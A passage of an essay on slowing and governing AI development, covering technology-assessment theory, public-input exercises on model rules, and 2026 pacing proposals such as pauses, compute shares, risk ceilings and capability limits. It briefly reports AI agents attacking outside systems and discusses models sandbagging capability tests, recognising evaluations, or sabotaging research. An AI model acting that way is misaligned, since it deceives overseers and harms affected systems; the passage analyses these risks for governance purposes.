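The most developed version comes largely from the Netherlands and Denmark. Ordinary technology assessment predicts the effects of a finished design so that governments can regulate it. Constructive technology assessment, as Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, define it, tries instead to bring more people into design, development and introduction. They name three strategies:

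- Technology forcing means demanding something that no existing product can do. A government could, for instance, refuse to buy any AI system that a hospital could not switch off without interrupting care.
- Strategic niche management means trying a technology in a protected setting, where makers and users can learn from each other before it has to compete in the market.
- Loci for alignment are places where makers, users and regulators regularly meet and adjust their plans to one another.

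Schot judges such efforts by whether participants anticipate a design's social effects, treat technical and social choices as one problem, and learn. Learning can be shallow, as when teachers help a developer improve its tutoring chatbot by pointing out that it gives away the answers. It can also be deep, as when they ask whether young children should have a chatbot tutor at all, a question few developers would think to raise.

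A Dutch project on meat substitutes used the method in the 1990s. Companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, and consumer and environmental groups met three times to discuss new protein foods. The developers discovered they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and several companies and universities started new research programmes. But according to Schot, the participants never discussed what people value in food, so the deeper kind of learning didn't happen.

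The people who build a technology also have to take part in public discussions about it. In 1995, residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic and came up with several workable ideas, but the engineers who designed the traffic system did not attend.

Responsible innovation is a broader framework that British researchers and funders took up in the 2010s. The version that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013 has four dimensions: innovators should anticipate what might happen, include people with other perspectives, reflect on their own purposes and assumptions, and change course in response. Genus and Stirling point out that anticipation here means exploring possibilities rather than making predictions.

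The fourth dimension is the hardest to satisfy because it may require giving something up. Stilgoe and his colleagues tried their framework on a British plan to spray water from a balloon through a kilometre-long hose, in preparation for cooling the climate with particles. The funders required the team to pass a review of its social and ethical preparations first, and postponed the test. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. Few AI companies have let outsiders conduct a review that could end a project.

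### Intelligent trial and error

Collingridge wanted societies to proceed by small, correctable steps. *Averting Catastrophe*, by the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988), explains why ordinary trial and error is not enough for dangerous technologies. A single trial may expose the whole world, and its effects may be permanent. Harm can also take decades to establish, as it did with the pesticide DDT, which took about 25 years. And there may be too many trials to monitor, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals that American companies were using.

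Their alternative has five rules:

1. Put protections in place beforehand, so that an error does limited damage.
2. When the danger is uncertain, prepare for the worst case rather than the likely one.
3. Test for harm deliberately instead of waiting for experience to reveal it.
4. Set priorities, because nobody can give every risk equal attention.
5. Learn from the errors that still happen.

OpenAI's trial of its long-running model followed several of these rules.

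Morone and Woodhouse found that the United States had used parts of this strategy for toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, although they had expected to find that it had bungled the regulation of risky technologies. They thought the strategy might help explain why no catastrophe had happened there, but allowed that the country might have been lucky or that the harm might not have shown up yet. Much of the harm from the greenhouse effect had not, so the record of success they described is weaker evidence than it was in 1988, although the rules still seem sensible.

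The fourth rule becomes harder to follow as the pace increases. Suppose a country has twelve people who can evaluate advanced AI models. If companies release three models a year, each model gets four person-years of evaluation. If they release twelve, each gets one. The country could train more evaluators, but that takes time.

### AI as a social experiment

If nobody can predict what AI will do in society, introducing it is an experiment. Van de Poel proposes that people openly treat it as one and ask whether it is acceptable to experiment with a particular AI system in a particular way, rather than whether AI is acceptable in general.

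Van de Poel gives three reasons why technologies have unintended consequences. Developers may have been careless, nobody could have foreseen the consequences, or the consequences may depend on events that have not happened yet. More careful design helps mainly with the first. AI systems that adapt to their surroundings are especially prone to the other two, because how they develop depends on the people they interact with and what they learn.

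Such experiments should therefore obey what van de Poel calls meta-values, which govern how a system changes over time. Three of them are central.

- **Transparency:** people can find out how and why the system changed.
- **Accountability:** someone has to answer for the change.
- **Reversibility:** people can return the system to an earlier state.

Designers should build these values in so firmly that the system cannot lose them as it adapts. Van de Poel would leave values such as fairness more open, because ideas of what is fair differ between settings and change over time.

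Van de Poel does not ask that every consequence of AI be reversible, which would be unrealistic. A bank, for example, could restore last year's lending model, but that would not compensate people who were denied loans under this year's model.

Consent is also a problem. A volunteer in a drug trial can refuse to join and can usually leave, but a pupil whose school adopts an AI tutor can do neither. The pupil's future employer is part of the experiment too. Van de Poel says that society needs new institutions for responsible experiments but does not describe them in detail. These institutions would at least have to decide who may agree to an experiment on behalf of everyone it affects, and when it has to stop.

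### How long taking part takes

Ordinary people can master a technical question, but they need time. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at its universities and asked a board of residents with no expertise in the field to review it. After about four months of meetings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions, and the city agreed.

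| Process | Typical or actual length |
|---|---|
| Cambridge residents' review of recombinant DNA | About four months |
| Public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour | One year |
| An international technical standard | About three years |
| The European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | Just over three years |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was setting records in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A company that released a model every five months would release two during a debate as long as Rotterdam's and seven while a standards body finished its work. At one every two months, it would release six during the debate and eighteen during the standards work.

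The AI Act shows how technology can change faster than the law meant to govern it. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, and the draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them halfway through the legislative process.

But a debate doesn't have to start again with every model. The question of whether a court may use AI to help decide sentences stays much the same from one year's model to the next. Principles and procedures can outlast many versions, although rules about particular abilities go out of date quickly. The need for deliberation is therefore a better reason to slow the adoption of AI in courts and schools than to slow every new release. It is also a reason to slow development if new abilities keep changing what people have to decide, as they did with the AI Act.

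Steen (2021) calls this kind of pace "Slow Innovation", after Slow Food, the Italian movement for careful growing and cooking. Slowness is a means of making room for the four dimensions of responsible innovation and for values other than speed.

The Slow AI movement applies a similar idea to everyday use. Illingworth (2026) describes it in *Slow AI* as a movement for critical AI literacy, in which people ask when AI is the right tool and when they should leave it alone. Illingworth compares the treatment of people who distrust AI with that of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose detailed knowledge of their land was treated as anecdote by government scientists. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the farmers' hills, and the scientists restricted sales of sheep. They said the restrictions would last a few weeks, because their models assumed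 that the soil would soon trap the caesium. But the models were based on lowland clay, and the hills were acidic peat. On some farms the restrictions lasted more than twenty years.

The case shows that experts can miss something important about a place because they did not ask the people who work there. It doesn't show that farmers are better than scientists at predicting radioactivity, and Illingworth doesn't say so. Nurses, teachers and clerks probably also know important things that experts could miss about the work that companies now want AI to do.

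### Two attempts to let the public shape a model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants submitted short statements through an online tool called Polis and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's. The researchers took the statements that had broad support, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles. Only about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, the principles it used to train its Claude models.

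Anthropic then trained a small model on each set of principles. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic did not release that model, but it later added a principle from the exercise on respect for disabled people to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked alternative answers to contentious requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI revised some passages of the Spec and left others unchanged.

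Both exercises had real effects, and they took much less time than passing a law. They show that companies can collect public views on a model's behaviour and use them in training without making the model less capable. But in Schot's terms this was the shallower kind of learning, because the participants could influence only how a model answers. Neither company asked them whether it should build the next model, how soon to release it, or whether schools should use it.

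### Is participation worth the trouble?

Public participation can be a token gesture. In 1996 the Dutch government set aside a year for the public to discuss whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour. Many senior officials and industry representatives stayed out of the open discussions and gave their opinions afterwards. Schot reports that 71% of surveyed participants thought citizens had little influence on the outcome. The government decided to build the harbour. Genus and Stirling describe this as a common pattern in which institutions invite the public to discuss an innovation but make the main commitments elsewhere, often earlier.

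Even so, Schot believes that without the discussion the government would not have agreed to study moving polluting activities out of the harbour, among other measures. A government or company could make participation less of a token gesture by announcing beforehand which decisions participants can change, ideally including whether to go ahead at all, and by explaining publicly why it rejects any recommendation.

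The participants may also be unrepresentative. A well-chosen sample of 1,000 Americans can represent American opinion fairly closely, but most people who use AI live outside the United States. How much this matters depends on what participation is for. Schot contrasts two views of democracy. On a pluralist view, organised groups that bargain on people's behalf, such as unions and patients' associations, represent them best. On the other view, individuals should take part themselves, learn about the issue and influence the decision. A vote on short statements does little for either purpose, because it involves no bargaining and gives participants little time to learn. Cambridge's board of residents did better by the standards of the second view, though only a few people could sit on it.

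A more fundamental objection is that people already steer technology without any forum. The Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016) reviews a book by Wallach, an ethicist who wants to slow the adoption of new technologies. The review argues, much like Wildavsky, that people can work out many of the problems new technologies raise only through continuing trial and error. *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* adds that societies usually adapt to major changes this way, although not always as critics would like.

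The history of the telephone supports this objection. Millions of customers discovered what the telephone was good for while the companies' planners were still trying to stop them from using it that way. A committee that met in 1890 to design the telephone with society might easily have agreed with the planners.

Leaving users to shape AI through their individual choices works less well when the people harmed are not the ones choosing. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but a job applicant cannot switch away from the AI an employer uses to sort applications. Individual choice also works badly if users cannot see the harm, or if leaving has become too hard by the time they do. So organised participation is most useful for AI that people cannot avoid and for steps that nobody can reverse. For most other uses, users will probably guide AI better than any forum, provided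 they can leave.

### Who should set the pace?

Vogt (2016) asked who, if anyone, should control the speed of innovation. Some people already influence the speed of AI. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) point out that Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees working on the language model GPT-3. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of the state planning agency. Siddarth and colleagues call for a wider variety of approaches to AI and for broad community involvement.

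Their view that pursuing AI that surpasses people is unproductive has held up poorly, because AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics. But their point about concentrated decisions does not depend on whether AI works, and if anything, it matters more now that AI does.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) responded that Amodei was the wrong person to lead it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere, but argues that each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could drop any part that hindered it.

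Karpf's main example is a proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from the company's investors. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts.

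This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluation, but outside evaluation could still be useful. A government could charge AI companies a fee and hire the evaluators itself, as several bank supervisors do. It could also bar evaluators from joining a company they had inspected for a year or two after they left their government job. They would still be only as independent as the government they answered to.

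Government control also doesn't settle whether the pace is legitimate. When the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a German doctor or a Kenyan programmer who relied on it lost access because of a decision by officials they could not vote out. They have no vote at Anthropic either, so they had no say over the model's release.

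## How could AI be paced, and what has been tried?

Anyone who wants to slow AI has to decide what to limit. A government or company could restrict who may use a new model, how much computing power goes into research, which models help with that research, how much danger a company may create, or how capable its models may become. According to premise 4, a slower pace keeps more choices open, but this is truer of some limits than others.

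### What people could limit

Shortly after the July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the United States: a pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a lag on the models used for AI research, and a ceiling on monthly risk. The table also includes staged release and capability limits.

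| Instrument | What it limits | What someone has to observe | Does it keep steps reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Who can use a new model | Who has access, and whether the weights are secure | Yes, while only the developer runs the model |
| Pause | Work on more capable models | That no computing power trains or improves models | It postpones new steps but undoes none |
| Minimum shares | Computing power left for capability research | What each computing job is for | It mostly postpones steps |
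| Lag on research models | How much the newest models help with AI research | Which model did which work | Partly, because people can find faults before a model helps build the next one |
| Risk ceiling | The estimated chance of catastrophe each month | The risk itself | Yes, if companies respond by withdrawing or containing dangerous models |
| Capability limit | How capable models may become | The true ability of unreleased models | It postpones each step until people meet a condition |

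### Staged release and pauses

In a staged release, a developer lets a few users try a new model before everyone else. This slows release but not development. The developer can easily check who has access, and can withdraw the model as long as nobody else has the weights. But staged release does not protect against what a model does before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

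Before calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments have the power to block or reverse the release of AI models that fail safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

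A pause restricts development too. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training new models. They can still earn money from existing ones. Compliance is fairly easy to check, because inspectors don't have to judge what kind of research a company is doing. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could make existing models cheaper to run.

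A pause prevents new irreversible steps while it lasts, but the state risk from existing models continues. If customers get all the computing power, none is left for safety research that needs it. The AI Futures Project regards this version of a pause as a stopgap.

Companies could also agree in advance on what would trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They study the ability, put precautions in place and resume only when they have met safety thresholds. In the mildest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

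IFP, a think tank, proposes a similar "if-then" rule for AI that automates AI research. If an activity crossed a risk threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as building applications. Both schemes use signposts, as Lempert recommends, so they depend on tests that models may be able to recognise.

### Minimum shares of computing power

A government could also let research continue with less computing power. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies must use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable.

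In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cutting the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 5% would initially slow that research to about a third of its previous speed, because speed grows with the square root of computing power. But the effect fades if companies keep adding chips. If total computing power doubles every six months, 5% of it after 20 months equals the original 50%.

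It is hard to tell safety research from capability research, because much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of everything they do with the safety share, along with most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its products would then have to give its competitors the same research for free.

Publication could also make the safety research less useful, since a company will not want to experiment on its best methods if it has to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. A share that small would do little harm even if companies misused all of it. The project would also forbid companies to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI, because otherwise they could disguise research as customer service.

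This rule mostly postpones steps, and the AI Futures Project expects most of the delay to come at lower levels of capability, when extra time is less useful. The rule also adds an irreversible step, publishing methods.

### Older models for research

Another option is to limit AI's role in building AI. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

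If AI is improving fast, the rule slows research considerably, because a nine-month-old model is much weaker than the latest one. If AI is improving slowly, the older model is nearly as good and the rule makes little difference, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

A lag before a new model helps to build its successor does more for reversibility than a plain delay of the same length. The public would probably use the model for months first, so people could find its faults while they could still keep it out of that work. Companies would also take longer to rely on models that could sabotage research or train the next model to share their goals.

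Auditors would have to decide which uses of the newest model count as AI research. Rewriting a model's training code clearly counts, but fixing a bug in a program that both researchers and customers use is harder to classify.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling would be the best option if governments could run it well. Several outside organisations would get the same access to an AI company as its employees and estimate the chance that its work in the coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

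That limit is not especially cautious. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The AI Futures Project accepts that 1% is enormously high, but thinks companies might struggle to keep the risk even that low while AI was advancing fast.

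A ceiling gives companies a reason to make AI safer as well as to slow down. A company could stay below it by withdrawing a model that behaves badly, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. Withdrawing a model would require staff with the authority to switch it off. A ceiling could therefore do more than the AI Futures Project's other options to preserve the ability to reverse course.

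The main weakness is that nobody can observe the risk. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%. If the government weights them equally, the average is 1.55% and the company has to slow down. If it gives the more optimistic assessor three-quarters of the weight, the average is about 0.8% and the company can carry on. Assessors are likely to disagree this widely under deep uncertainty.

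Companies would also press assessors for lower figures, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse this way because they apply equally to every frontier company and a breach is easier to prove.

### Capability limits

A government could instead limit what models can do, as measured by something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Auditors would have to test unreleased models. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability emerged, and by having AI systems search the company's research records.

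A capability limit by itself only delays the next level of AI. It does more if, before raising the limit, people must show that they can detect and correct the failures of that next level.

### The 2023 letter and the first restricted model

The first well-known attempt to slow AI had little effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signatories. According to Longterm Wiki, no major AI company paused, and there was no meaningful slowdown during those months. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter gave competing companies no way to check whether the others had stopped.

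In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. The restriction had given defenders a head start of about two months, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the model at any point. But the restriction only delayed wide release and did not slow development. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the public still got a model of this class sooner than the earlier trend implied.

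### The statements of July and September

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked for less than the 2023 letter. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who would be among the people who had to carry out a slowdown. One of them, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, commented that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

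On September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about AI, Amodei called for a slowdown. As Berkowitz reports, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay within nine hours, although Hassabis said the details needed working through. Amodei did not propose a halt to training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

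1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, like that of employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says the evaluators in the first step would get offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company kept its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Evaluators do not slow AI development themselves, but most of the limits above would be hard to enforce without them. Anthropic committed to the step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Karpf's doubts about who pays the evaluators apply to both companies.

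For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require testing models before release. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is imperfect because satellites, which could count missile silos, cannot see what a data centre is computing.

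### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

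*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The accord supports part of Amodei's first step, but controls and audits slow anyone down only if someone acts on what they find. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

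OpenAI presented a range of more independent AI products on the same day. Basu recounts that while Altman was still speaking, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised months before OpenAI's models first attacked outside systems. If that is right, internal audits are not enough unless someone outside the company can also see the warnings.

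### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined an American law based on five principles:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Models would go through tests and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.
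- The frontier as a whole would advance at a controlled pace.

Amodei's earlier proposal, modelled on aviation, mainly concerned which models companies could release. The last two principles would also limit development. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. By November, Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, including starting to work with embedded evaluators.

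### Limits measured by perplexity

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and cross each one only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

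On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports on their call for companies to agree on such limits.

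Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair if companies can raise the limits whenever they like. But a limit that rises only after someone independent has approved the safeguards would be a real constraint, quite close to the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem. OpenAI's two principles leave open who would give that approval.

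Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game perplexity, and that a limit on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

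Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. It studied reasoning models with downloadable weights and found that, among models of equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that it would. Companies that could no longer improve the first stage of training would presumably work harder on the later ones, so the slowdown could well be smaller.

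Even so, perplexity may be a useful measure among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a good candidate and quotes a METR staff member who considers it better than measuring computing power alone. Companies keep learning to do more with the same computing power, and perplexity reflects some of that progress.

### What stands in the way

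Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But the Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle when a company slows down by itself or when Congress imposes a limit on all companies. Slowing down alone is the option companies least want, so the law strengthens the case for legislation.

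Legislation is difficult to pass without the President's support. ABC News lists Trump's pushback among the main obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" AI. The AI Futures Project believes the government could make companies pace development now, with almost no preparation, though some measures might need approval from Congress. If so, lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than lack of tools, at least in the United States.

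Commercial pressure also remains strong. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, but also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay protects OpenAI from the demands of the stock market, but it still faces demands from its existing investors.

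Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies to some policies more than others. Large companies can afford compulsory tests and resident evaluators more easily than new ones can, so these requirements could protect today's leaders unless small developers were exempt. A rule that let frontier companies use only 5% of their computing power for capability research would hold back the leaders most.

The companies' motives are open to question too. Berkowitz points out that legislators were already demanding action in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Endorsing a milder slowdown may have been the companies' best hope of avoiding a harsher one. Even if that was their motive, the policy could still be good.

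### Has anything slowed?

AI companies show no sign of slowing their releases. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reports Pachocki's call for common safety standards alongside the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model's successor about two months later, and Anthropic also released a new model in November.

Measures of capability show no slowdown either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

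It is too early to judge the September endorsements, which are less than three months old. Companies had probably begun work on their November models before Amodei's essay appeared. A company could have slowed its research while still releasing models it had already trained, or held back releases without slowing its research. Nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced if the companies had promised nothing.

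The companies hold better evidence, such as the share of computing power that each gives to capability research and the test scores of its unreleased models. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the computing figure or share it with outsiders. The perplexity figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are a start, because they show a trend that outsiders can compare later models with. If later models fall short of that trend, the first stage of training has slowed, although reinforcement learning may have sped up to compensate.

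So far, the companies have used embedded evaluators and shared measurements to make a slowdown somewhat easier to verify, without visibly slowing down. That is roughly what the July statement asked for. It preserves the option to slow AI later, but each release of weights or methods in the meantime is as hard to take back as before.
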